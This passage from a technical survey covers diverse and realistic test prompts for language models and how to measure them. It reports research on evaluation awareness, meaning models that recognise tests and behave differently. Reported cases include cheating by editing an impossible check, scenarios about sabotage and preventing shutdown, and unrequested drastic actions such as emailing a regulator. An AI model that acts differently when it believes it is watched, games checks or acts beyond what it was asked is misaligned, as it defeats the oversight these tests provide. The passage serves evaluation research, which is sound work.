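The same calculation for sets of 100 shows the advantage over the two distances:

| 100 prompts | Mean pairwise distance | Nearest-neighbour distance | Vendi Score |
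|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, 100 copies | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 unrelated prompts, 10 copies of each | 0.91 | 0 | 10 |
| 50 unrelated prompts, 2 copies of each | 0.99 | 0 | 50 |
| 100 unrelated prompts | 1 | 1 | 100 |

These figures assume that unrelated prompts have a similarity of 0, which is rarely true of real embeddings. In Schaeffer and colleagues' study, even replies with different ideas typically had a similarity of about 0.7. If four prompts with different ideas all had that similarity to one another, their Vendi Score would be about 2.2, hardly more than the score for two pairs of exact duplicates in the table. A tester therefore can't infer the number of ideas in a set from its Vendi Score without knowing what similarity the embedding model usually gives to different ideas.

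A tester also should not use the Vendi Score as the effective number of independent prompts when calculating a margin of error, because the effective number depends on the target model's scores. The four subtraction stories could have a fairly high Vendi Score even if the model passes all of them or fails all of them.

### Subjects and skills

Another approach is to sort the prompts into categories, such as subjects or skills, and count. If a share *p* of the prompts falls into each category, the entropy is

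H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

and exp(H) is the effective number of categories. For the arithmetic prompts sorted by operation, it is 1 for the stories and 4 for the other set, the reverse of the order by wording. A simpler figure is coverage of the list, which is the share of categories with at least one prompt.

Coverage alone can be misleading. If a generator writes 1,000 prompts for a list of 20 subjects, with 981 on one subject and one on each of the other 19, coverage is 100% but the effective number of subjects is about 1.2.

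Both figures depend on the list of categories. Near-copies within a category don't lower either figure, and a subject missing from the list can't show up as a gap. Someone also has to assign the prompts to categories. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic version that flattens the embeddings onto a two-dimensional map, divides the map into a grid and computes the entropy over the squares. This version needs no list, but the flattening is partly random, so the result can differ between runs.

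Prompts are harder to sort by skill than by subject, because a prompt's wording may not show which skill it tests. For example, the random attributes in Yuan and colleagues' maths generator varied the questions' wording and subjects, but apparently not the skills they tested.

### Ratings from a judge

A tester can also have a language model read the whole set and rate its variety, for instance from 1 to 5. The tester can tell the model which differences matter, for example by asking it to ignore names and objects and consider only the calculation. The tester can do the same with the formulas above only by changing how they compare prompts.

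A language model used as a judge can favour a set of sentences because of where it appears in the prompt. When Zhang, Peng and Bollegala asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more varied, it chose the second 87% of the time, even though they had shuffled the order. They then had it rate each set separately, five times, and averaged the ratings.

A judge that sees only a few prompts at a time can also miss repetition in a large set. Suppose 1,000 prompts consist of 500 pairs of exact duplicates, and the tester divides them at random into groups of ten. On average, only four or five of the 500 pairs would have both copies in the same group, so the judge would see almost no repetition even though half the set is redundant.

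### Sample size, text length and embedding model

A bigger set from the same generator can seem more or less varied, depending on the measure. Distinct-n tends to fall, because common phrases keep recurring while new ones become rarer. The Vendi Score tends to rise, because it can't exceed the number of prompts in the set. If similarity is measured as the cosine between embeddings, the score also can't exceed the number of dimensions in each embedding. Su and colleagues' main embedding model, MiniLM, has 384 dimensions, so even 10,000 unrelated prompts can't score above 384.

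The similarity function determines whether the Vendi score settles as the set grows. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) proves that it does for functions like cosine similarity, which put an upper limit on the score. In the paper's experiments, the score did not settle for the Gaussian kernel, which has no such limit. The safest way to compare generators is to use the same number of randomly drawn prompts from each.

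Text length also affects measures of variety, especially measures of wording. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compares 500 news articles with their own first three sentences. The full articles averaged 452 words and had a compression ratio of 2.62, while the openings averaged 76 words and had a ratio of 2.37, which made the openings look more varied. Self-BLEU depended much less on length. The paper recommends always reporting length, and cuts all texts to the length of the shortest for a fair comparison. For test prompts, this could remove the details that make two long prompts different.

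The embedding model determines which differences a diversity score captures. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding model trained on meaning, the Vendi Scores were close, at 89.0 for the human essays and 83.8 for the machine-written ones. With an embedding model trained on writing style, the scores were 3.3 and 1.57. A tester who used only the meaning-based embedding model would miss how uniform the machine-written essays were in style.

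Two embedding models trained on meaning can also give different results. Su and colleagues found that with one model, mean pairwise distance was poor at detecting how evenly texts were spread over topics, but with another it was good. By contrast, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that on 500 pairs of chatbot replies, the correlations between embedding similarity and other measures were largely the same with three embedding models. But similar correlations don't make the raw scores comparable, so a threshold such as "similarity above 0.8" has to be set separately for each model.

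### Agreement with human judgement

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, designed the test that later studies build on. They asked crowdworkers to write five replies to a prompt that differed as much as possible in content. The same workers then picked one of their replies and rephrased it five times. A good measure of content should give the first kind of set a higher score than the second. Other workers rated the sets from 1 to 5, with ten ratings for each. The rank correlations with the kind of set were:

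| Measure | Story endings | Replies to online comments | Completions of a three-word opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Embedding similarity (Sentence-BERT) | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Embeddings did much better than word counts but not quite as well as people. Tevet and Berant also tested sets that differed only in the temperature of the model that wrote them. In that test, distinct-n reached 0.76 to 0.91 and matched or beat the human ratings. They concluded that temperature mostly changes the wording of a text, not its content.

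That makes the temperature test easy to pass. In *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced DCScore, which treats each text as its own category and measures how easily a classifier could tell the texts apart. Its scores correlated with three people's rankings at between 0.79 and 0.90. But the ranked sets were generated at different temperatures, and on such sets even distinct-n correlated with temperature at 0.97 or higher. The result is therefore weak evidence that DCScore measures variety of content. The measure proposed in *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective* (2026) beat its rivals in every temperature comparison, but was less consistently ahead in matching human scores.

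Zhang, Peng and Bollegala controlled the variety of a set of sentences by changing how many were paraphrases of others, instead of changing the temperature. They compared 12 measures of diversity with GPT-4o's ratings on thousands of pairs of sets. To check GPT-4o's ratings, five trained annotators judged 70 of the pairs, and their judgements matched GPT-4o's 80.6% of the time on average. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another, with a kappa of 0.45 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

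Self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o 48% to 53% of the time, which is about chance, while the Vendi Score on embeddings agreed 73% to 81% of the time. Much of the gap came from sets of deliberate nonsense, such as sentences with their words shuffled. On sensible sentences alone, self-BLEU agreed 67% to 74% of the time and the Vendi Score 73% to 78%. Self-BLEU can therefore serve as a rough check on prompts from a competent generator, but not from one that has begun to write gibberish. Embeddings don't fully solve this problem, since the average distance between sentences rose from 26.8 to 42.0, on a scale of 100, when a model wrote grammatical nonsense instead of normal sentences.

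How well a diversity measure matches human judgement also depends on the task, so a measure that works for stories may not work for maths problems. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025), people judged whether replies differed in ways that mattered for the request. Across all tasks, their judgements had a correlation of 0.80 with diversity measured by embeddings, 0.64 by vocabulary and 0.26 by compression. For individual types of task, the correlation for embeddings ranged from 0.43 to 0.82.

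Newer methods have not clearly outperformed embeddings. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) measures how well a base language model can predict one text after reading the others in the set. If the texts are repetitive, the last one should be easy to predict. To stop random characters from scoring highly, the method multiplies the result by a measure of how plausible each text is on its own. It worked best on one part of Tevet and Berant's data, where its scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the intended diversity, compared with 0.80 for sentence embeddings. The method could in principle pick up patterns that an embedding misses, and it may improve as base models do.

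Human ratings of diversity are an imperfect standard because writing quality can affect them. In pilot tests, Tevet and Berant noticed that people gave varied but badly written sets low diversity ratings, so they told raters to ignore quality. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) suggests that the same effect may explain its October results, where one of three training methods did worse with human raters than with automatic measures. Even so, the paper's own diversity score matched the human ranking of the methods more closely than embedding distance did.

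In most of these studies, people rated sets of four to ten short texts, because they struggle with more. Su and colleagues tested larger sets without human raters by building sets whose correct order was known in advance. Each set had 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, and they varied one property at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or how different the topics were. They then checked whether each of 21 measures put the sets in the right order. With their main embedding model, the average correlation with the correct order over the three properties was 0.82 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.77 for the Vendi Score. Graph entropy, which measures how evenly the distances from each text to all the others are distributed, did best at 0.88. Mean pairwise distance did so much worse that they advise against it.

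By contrast, the mean pairwise distance was nearly as good as the Vendi Score on Zhang, Peng and Bollegala's sets of four sentences. Set size may explain the different results, since averaging over pairs becomes less sensitive as the number of distinct items grows. Su and colleagues' result is more relevant to large sets of test prompts, though sentences from an encyclopedia are not much like requests to a chatbot.

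Different measures can rank two sets in the same order but give different sizes for the gap between them. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ideas from people with ideas from a model given no special instructions. People's ideas were more varied by every method, but the standardised gap was 2.4 to 3.3 times as large with one embedding measure as with counts of categories. A claim that one generator is "twice as diverse" as another therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used. In November, *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) noted that researchers had still hardly discussed whether judges, embeddings and word counts agree.

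### Coverage of what users ask

All the measures so far, apart from coverage of a list, describe how much the prompts in a set differ from each other. They don't show whether the set contains what users ask. Suppose a tester generates 1,000 prompts spread evenly over 50 branches of law. The effective number of subjects is 50, and the Vendi Score may also be high. But if only 2% of users' messages concern law, the set contains nothing like the other 98%.

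Conversely, a set of prompts can represent users well but have little variety. A random sample of real messages, for example, may contain hundreds of near-identical requests for help with essays. Friedman and Dieng similarly found that some image generators produced every category in a labelled collection but still had a lower Vendi Score than the collection itself.

To measure coverage of users' requests, a tester needs a reference set, such as a sample from a chat log. One measure is the share of reference prompts that have a close match among the generated ones:

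coverage = (number of reference prompts with a generated prompt within distance r) / (number of reference prompts)

If the tester sets r too high, almost any set will seem to cover everything. Coverage also never falls as the generator writes more prompts, so a fair comparison of two generators needs the same number of prompts from each. A less direct method, reverse perplexity, trains a small language model on the generated texts and measures how well it predicts human-written ones. A model trained only on questions about law would be bad at predicting a request for a recipe.

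A set of prompts with high coverage can still have the wrong proportions of subjects. One generated prompt about recipes might match thousands of real ones, but it counts only once in the average score. To estimate a failure rate, the tester has to weight the prompts by how common their subjects are in real use. A search for rare failures doesn't need this weighting.

The quality of the reference set also limits how useful coverage is as a measure. Zhu and colleagues note that reference data takes time to collect and can introduce its own biases. For example, a generator tuned to match WildChat would write many requests for stories and few for code, regardless of what users of the product being tested want.

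## Measuring whether prompts look like real use

A set of generated prompts can cover the same subjects as a chat log and still look nothing like it, for instance because every message is polite, complete and free of typos. Testers have three main ways to measure such differences.

A *discriminator test* shows whether a judge can tell generated prompts from real ones. The judge sees one of each, in random order, and must pick the real one. The result is the share of pairs in which it picks the generated prompt, which some researchers call the *realism win rate*. A rate of 50% means the judge can't tell them apart. A rate above 50% means the generated prompts fit the judge's idea of a real prompt better than real ones do, which suggests that the two still differ.

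A comparison of *feature distributions* shows how the two sets differ. The tester chooses some features, such as length or politeness, and compares how often each value occurs, as Zhou and colleagues did for simulated customers. If a share *pᵢ* of the real messages and a share *qᵢ* of the generated ones fall into category *i*, a simple measure of the difference is

D = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Suppose 60% of real messages are short, 30% medium and 10% long, while generated messages are 20% short, 40% medium and 40% long. Then D = ½ × (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.4. If a message is equally likely to be real or generated, a judge who sees only its length can be right at most (1 + D) / 2 = 70% of the time. The tester can use the comparison to see what to fix, but only for features they thought to measure.

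The third measure is the target model's *evaluation awareness*, meaning whether it recognises a test. Testers can look for signs of it in what the model writes unprompted, or they can show the model a finished conversation and ask whether it came from a test. Counting unprompted mentions underestimates awareness if the model sometimes recognises a test without mentioning it. Asking raises a possibility the model might not have considered, so *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) treats the answers as an upper limit. When the target model is also the judge in a discriminator test, the result measures its evaluation awareness too.

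### Why silence proves little

Some models write no reasoning before they reply, so they have little opportunity to mention a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, that such models mention testing less than 1% of the time, though their behaviour does not clearly suggest that they are unaware of it. Other models write out their reasoning, but it is an incomplete record of what led to the reply.

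Researchers who can examine a model's internal workings find signs that it processes test prompts differently from real ones, even when its text doesn't show this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt, to separate the two kinds of prompt. In all six models studied, the best probe had an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probe may partly detect differences in style that have no effect on the replies.

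Anthropic looked for both kinds of sign in Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that part of the company's safety report, 6.5% of the model's turns showed internal signs of awareness that it did not state. The model stated awareness in 1.1% of turns, and in most of those the internal method had found nothing. Another 9.4% of turns were unclear. Excluding those, someone who read only the model's text would have missed about 86% of the turns with some sign of awareness. Internal signs appeared in about 29% of conversations.

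### Asking the model

Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). As Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues describe it, the study asked nine models whether each of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from a test or from real use. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task.

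Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three American companies did best in its family. Many of the tests were short questions with fixed answers, which may be easier to recognise as tests than a simulated conversation.

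The wording of the question has a large effect on whether a model identifies a transcript as a test. Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model, which lowered some models' AUROC by up to 0.08 compared with questions chosen for each model. GPT-5.4 almost never identified transcripts from two sets of work tasks as tests when asked about the motive behind the tasks, but it did so about 90% of the time or more when asked where the same transcripts came from.

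Scores also depend on which model appears in the real transcripts. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had six models judge how much real coding sessions with each of the six looked like tests. Every judge rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. The identity of the model in the session explained 11.25% of the variance in scores, although all the sessions were real. The difference persisted when the judge model rewrote up to nine of the last messages. Deployment simulation replaces only the last reply, so the earlier messages may still carry traces of the original model's style. The simplest remedy is to use real transcripts from the same family of models as the judge.

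A question that mentions testing may make every transcript seem more suspicious. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not change if the question raises them all equally. However, AUROC does not correct for a model that recognises a test and denies it, and nobody has yet checked whether models do this when asked.

Ratings of single transcripts are harder to interpret than choices between pairs. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). The model confidently rated some real coding sessions as tests. A judge that leans too far towards rating transcripts as tests can still choose correctly between two of them, so they preferred pairwise comparisons.

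Comparing prompts in pairs has its own weakness. When Kissane and colleagues paired real transcripts with each other, Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick harmful requests from WildChat as the tests and ordinary coding sessions as the real use. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. A model can therefore pick a generated prompt as the test because its subject is harmful, even if its wording is realistic. Ideally, the real prompts should involve similar subjects and risks, but such prompts are hard to find for rare situations.

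### Cues in the task and in the environment

Much of the work on realism concerns Petri, the tool that the newer version of Bloom runs on. A model called the auditor receives a seed, here an instruction that describes what to test. It writes the target model's standing instructions, invents its tools, and then writes every user message and tool output. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. Because the auditor writes the tool outputs too, a fake-looking list of files can reveal the test as easily as a strange request can.

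*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes cues in the task, such as an unusually high-stakes assignment, from cues in the environment, such as implausible user behaviour or tool output. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined whether models working as research assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed case. To make the environment realistic, the researchers studied the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to its model, and copied the agent's instructions, tools and way of managing long conversations.

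They then compared three kinds of transcript:

- real sessions in which the institute's staff used Claude Code
- the same tasks, summarised by a model and acted out by the auditor in the simulated environment
- sabotage scenarios in the simulated environment

The first two kinds share their tasks, so a judge that can tell them apart must be using the environment. Of the three Claude models tested as judges, the best, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, was right in 62% of pairs, and the others did no better than chance. With the sabotage scenarios, all three could tell which transcript came from a test, and their explanations often mentioned the high stakes. Copying the environment had removed most of the cues that these models could detect, but they could still recognise a test from its task.

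Souly and colleagues argue that task cues may sometimes be harmless. If the same request would make the model equally suspicious in real use, the test still predicts how the model would behave there. This argument applies to requests the model will actually receive, but it is weaker for scenarios too contrived for any real user to produce.

They also counted unprompted mentions of testing:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
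|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 never mentioned testing, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning. A mention also doesn't prove that the model believed it was in a test. Models often raised the possibility, carried on with the task and later reasoned as though the situation were real. The auditor can also go back and retry part of a conversation. If it does this whenever the target model mentions a test, the last version will contain few mentions. Souly and colleagues therefore report results for the last version, for any version, and as an average over all versions.

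### Petri's realism classifier

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) introduced two remedies for environment cues. One is a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's turns before the target model sees it and returns implausible ones to the auditor for rewriting. The classifier has to leave task cues alone, because testing how a model uses unusual authority requires giving it that authority. Anthropic concedes that the boundary between environment cues and task cues is not always clear, and that the classifier sometimes flags too many turns or too few.

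The other remedy was to rewrite the seeds by hand. Vague seeds had left the auditor to invent details, often badly, so the researchers added background, including specific names and places. They also removed explicit mentions of a lack of oversight, made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and moved those opportunities later in the conversation.

Anthropic tested both remedies on ten target models, with two auditors and three judges. On Claude models, evaluation awareness fell by a median of 21.7% with the new seeds, 37.2% with the classifier and 47.3% with both. These drops are relative, so a 47.3% drop would take a rate of 40% down to about 21%. If the remedies worked independently, their combined drop would be about 51% (1 − 0.783 × 0.628). The actual drop is close to that, which suggests that the remedies mostly remove different cues.

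These figures count only awareness stated in the target model's output. The researchers used such statements to revise the prompts, so they may have removed cues mentioned in outputs more effectively than other cues. Anthropic expects that unstated awareness fell too, but says it has no concrete evidence of how much.

The remedies left rates of misbehaviour mostly about the same, but several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. The transcripts suggested that this was probably because some target models had missed or ignored the situation they were supposed to face, which a tester could mistake for an improvement in safety. Suppose a test places evidence of fraud in a company's files to see whether the model reports it to the police. If the evidence is in the first file, the model will find it but may suspect a test. If it is in the thirtieth, among invoices and meeting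 notes, the model may never open it, and the judge will record that it did nothing drastic. A tester can avoid this mistake by checking whether the target model came across the evidence, and by reporting separately the rollouts in which it did not.

### Giving the auditor real material

Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real standing instructions, tool definitions and code to copy from. In their main test, the target model had to fix a bug without changing the automatic checks, one of which was impossible to pass. They wanted to see whether it would cheat by editing that check. Over 50 rollouts, the realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, with Sonnet 4.5 as auditor, target and judge.

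For one scenario, they also counted the reasons the judge gave when it correctly identified the test. With real material, the judge was much less likely to call the transcript "too clean", and it mentioned unrealistic user behaviour and artificial pressure less often. It mentioned inconsistent tool output slightly more often, probably because a complicated environment is harder for the auditor to keep track of.

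Real material helped much less in a scenario where the target model learns that it will soon be shut down and can prevent it. The win rate stayed near 0% with the library alone. A more detailed seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library to that seed raised it to 19.3%. As in the UK study, the task was the main obstacle to realism.

Making each message realistic doesn't necessarily make the conversation realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that a tool for writing realistic user messages improved the first message of a test but not the whole transcript. It recommends improving the scenario and the structure of the conversation instead. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* takes that approach by planning the files, instructions and tools in advance to reduce task cues.

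Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in the realistic tests as in the unrealistic ones. For that model and task, using obviously artificial tests does not seem to have distorted the earlier result, although a small difference might not show up in 50 rollouts.

### Refining every turn

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, spend more computation on each of the auditor's turns. Their method, *critique refinement*, works as follows:

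1. The auditor drafts its next turn.
2. A copy of the target model reads the draft and explains how to make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor rewrites the draft.
4. Another copy of the target model compares the two versions, and the one that looks more real survives.
5. Steps 2 to 4 run a second time on the surviving version.

In the main experiments, four drafts go through this process separately. The four results then compete in a knockout contest, and the winner is the turn sent to the target model.

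For coding tests, a second method, DISH, runs the target model inside real agent software, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and intercepts the traffic between the software and the model. The standing instructions and tool definitions are then real, but the auditor still invents the user's messages and the tools' output. Anthropic describes an add-on called Dish in its announcement of Petri's third version.

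Ahlqvist and colleagues tested critique refinement on 149 seeds and DISH on 24 coding seeds, half of them rephrased versions of the other half. Each target model judged its own tests against real transcripts from WildChat and Claude Code. The realism win rates were:

| Target model and judge | All seeds: ordinary Petri | All seeds: critique refinement | Coding seeds: ordinary Petri | Coding seeds: DISH |
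|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Combining DISH with a single-draft version of critique refinement gave the highest rate on the coding seeds for every model, including 9% for GPT-5.5. With DISH alone, only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant.

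Every figure is far below 50%, so all five models could still identify most of the tests. Each row has a different judge, so the rows don't show which model received the most realistic tests. In a related experiment, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred the test to the real transcript in 66% of pairs even before refinement, but this reflects Haiku's judging more than the quality of the tests.

The results for critique refinement are also partly circular. Copies of the target model guided the revisions and another copy measured the outcome, so part of the gain may come from matching what that particular model rates as realistic. The target model also mentioned testing unprompted less often, which is some further support, but this evidence comes from the same model. A discriminator test with an unrelated judge would be a better check.

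Adding rounds of criticism helped much more than adding drafts. On a sample of 50 seeds, 16 rounds on one draft raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 34%, while choosing the best of up to eight unrevised drafts barely changed it. Each round of criticism identifies specific faults to fix, and the fixes accumulate, whereas another draft from the same auditor tends to have the same faults.

As the tests became more realistic, they followed their seeds less closely. A judge scored how well each test kept to its purpose. With GPT-5.5 as the target, this score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1, and it fell less for the other models. To find the cause, the researchers replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time on ten seeds, and only replacing the critic restored the score. GPT-5.5's criticisms mentioned the test's specific aim about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8's. Realism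 also improved on seeds where the test had kept to its purpose, so drifting off the subject does not explain the gains.

Greater realism also changed which misbehaviour the tests revealed. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in ordinary Petri tests was largely drastic action nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator after finding evidence of wrongdoing. The realistic versions left out the blunt orders and unreachable managers that had provoked it, and the model's score for concerning behaviour fell. Sonnet 4.6 had refused openly harmful requests but went along with similar harm when it came up gradually in routine work, and its score rose. Making a test more realistic can therefore change a model's score by changing the situation, even if the model's suspicion that it is being tested has no effect.

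Testers could instead use the extra computation to run longer tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30 and let it try several approaches. The worst conversation from each long test showed more concerning behaviour than the conversations from critique refinement, but was much less realistic. With Sonnet 4.6, picking the most realistic conversation instead gave a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same seeds. Long tests are therefore better for finding misbehaviour in a model that behaves the same way when it suspects a test. If the model might behave differently, realistic tests are better.

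The researchers also repeated the UK institute's check by starting tests from the first message of 50 real Claude Code sessions. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither method alone raised the win rate to 20%. In the UK study, the best judge's 62% accuracy corresponds to a win rate of 38%. The newer models may be better at detecting simulated environments, but the two studies also used different environments and judge instructions. Replaying real conversations avoids much of this problem, since GPT-5.2 classified simulated replies to real messages as tests about as rarely as it classified real conversations as tests.

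### Measurements on recent models

Evaluation awareness has already prevented at least one assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* notes that an outside tester declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned testing too often for the results to be reliable. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 5 says the model mentions testing significantly more often than its predecessors. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness was more common than the company believed.

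*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. The research lab behind this finding tested models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic measured whether awareness of being evaluated influenced the model's behaviour. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal workings reviewed each test conversation, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal signs of awareness were connected to a specific choice or action. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of conversations reached this score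 for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 29% for Mythos Preview is not comparable, because it includes conversations in which awareness had no visible effect. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made it better or worse.

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six handled these situations worse in tests than in comparable real work, whereas researchers usually worry that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. For example, an agent might continue despite a warning because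 it thinks the warning is part of a test of persistence.

Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Stating the test's true purpose and stating a false one each changed the success rate substantially, but in opposite directions. Asking a model what it thinks a test is for may therefore reveal more than measuring whether it recognises the test.

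In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in a coding environment that offers an opportunity to cheat. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the share of rollouts with cheating fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is still compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the stated purpose matters more than the mere fact of a test, because the added line also hints that the benchmark is about behaviour. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it tests only one added line in one environment.

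## Searching for prompts that meet a stated objective

The measures of variety and realism described so far apply to a finished set of prompts, but a tester can also use a measure to steer the generator. The generator proposes a kind of test and writes some prompts for it. A program then runs models on the prompts and computes a score, which the generator uses to propose a better test. Unlike reinforcement learning, this search leaves the generator's parameters unchanged and changes only its input text from round to round.

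### AutoBencher

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, searched over short descriptions of tests, such as "timeline of the Industrial Revolution". For a factual subject, one run works as follows:

1. GPT-4 Turbo proposes five descriptions. From the second round on, it sees how accurately a target model answered questions on the earlier ones.
2. A program drops any description that isn't *salient*, meaning important enough to test. The matching Wikipedia article must have had at least 500,000 views.
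3. GPT-4 Turbo reads relevant Wikipedia articles and writes 50 questions with answers for each remaining description.
4. A target model answers the questions without seeing the articles, and the program records its accuracy for the next round.
5. After eight rounds, the program scores every description on the full objective, using 17 models. GPT-4 Turbo then writes a larger test of 300 to 500 questions for the best one.

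The articles let the generator write questions that it could not answer without them. When Li and colleagues left the articles out for economics, the best models answered every question correctly and the median model answered 95% correctly. For maths, the generator instead writes Python code that computes each answer.

The full objective has three parts. *Difficulty* is the error rate of the best model, and *separability* is how widely the models' accuracies spread around their mean. *Novelty* is how badly earlier tests predict the ranking of the models. The prediction comes from a regression that estimates each model's accuracy from its accuracies on those tests.

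difficulty = 1 − highest accuracy

separability = mean of |accuracy − mean accuracy|

novelty = 1 − rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracies

total = novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability

The factor of 10 puts separability on a similar scale to the other two. Salience is not part of the sum, so a high total can't make up for an unimportant subject.

Suppose three models have taken one earlier test, and the search has produced two candidates, one on the Second World War and one on Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford:

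| | Earlier test | Second World War | Fordism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 45% |
| Model B | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Model C | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Difficulty | | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Separability | | 0.067 | 0.10 |
| Novelty | | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 0.77 | 1.90 |

On the Fordism test, the accuracies average 45% and differ from that mean by 0, 15 and 15 points, so the separability is 0.10. The regression predicts the order A, B, C, but the actual order is B, A, C, which gives a rank correlation of 0.5. The Fordism test therefore wins. Oddly, a test that exactly reversed the earlier ranking could score 0 for novelty, because the regression would fit a downward line and predict the new order perfectly.

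The results date from 2024, when GPT-4 and Claude 3 were the leading models. Li and colleagues report that their generated tests were 22% more difficult than human-made tests and had a 27% lower rank correlation. In history, the best model's error rate rose from 10% to 44%. Google's Gemini Pro, which had an average rank of 6 on human-made economics tests, came 16th on questions about Fordism. Difficulty fell from 0.606 to 0.113 on multilingual questions, and separability fell from 0.178 to 0.122 in maths, although the researchers write that the improvements held in every domain.

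The choice of description also depends partly on chance. With 50 questions, separability has a standard deviation of about 0.022, which becomes 0.22 in the total after multiplying by 10. Two descriptions whose totals differ by less than that could easily rank in the opposite order with a different set of questions. Scoring the winner again on new questions gives a fairer estimate, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

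### Aiming for a chosen difficulty

BeTaL, which Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Automating Benchmark Design*, aims for a chosen accuracy instead of the greatest difficulty.

BeTaL adjusts the settings of a program that generates problems and computes their answers. In one spatial task, objects move and turn on a square board, and the settings include the board's width and the number of moves. A designer model proposes settings, the target model attempts a small sample of problems, and the designer receives the resulting accuracy before it proposes again. After ten rounds, BeTaL keeps the settings that brought accuracy closest to the desired level.

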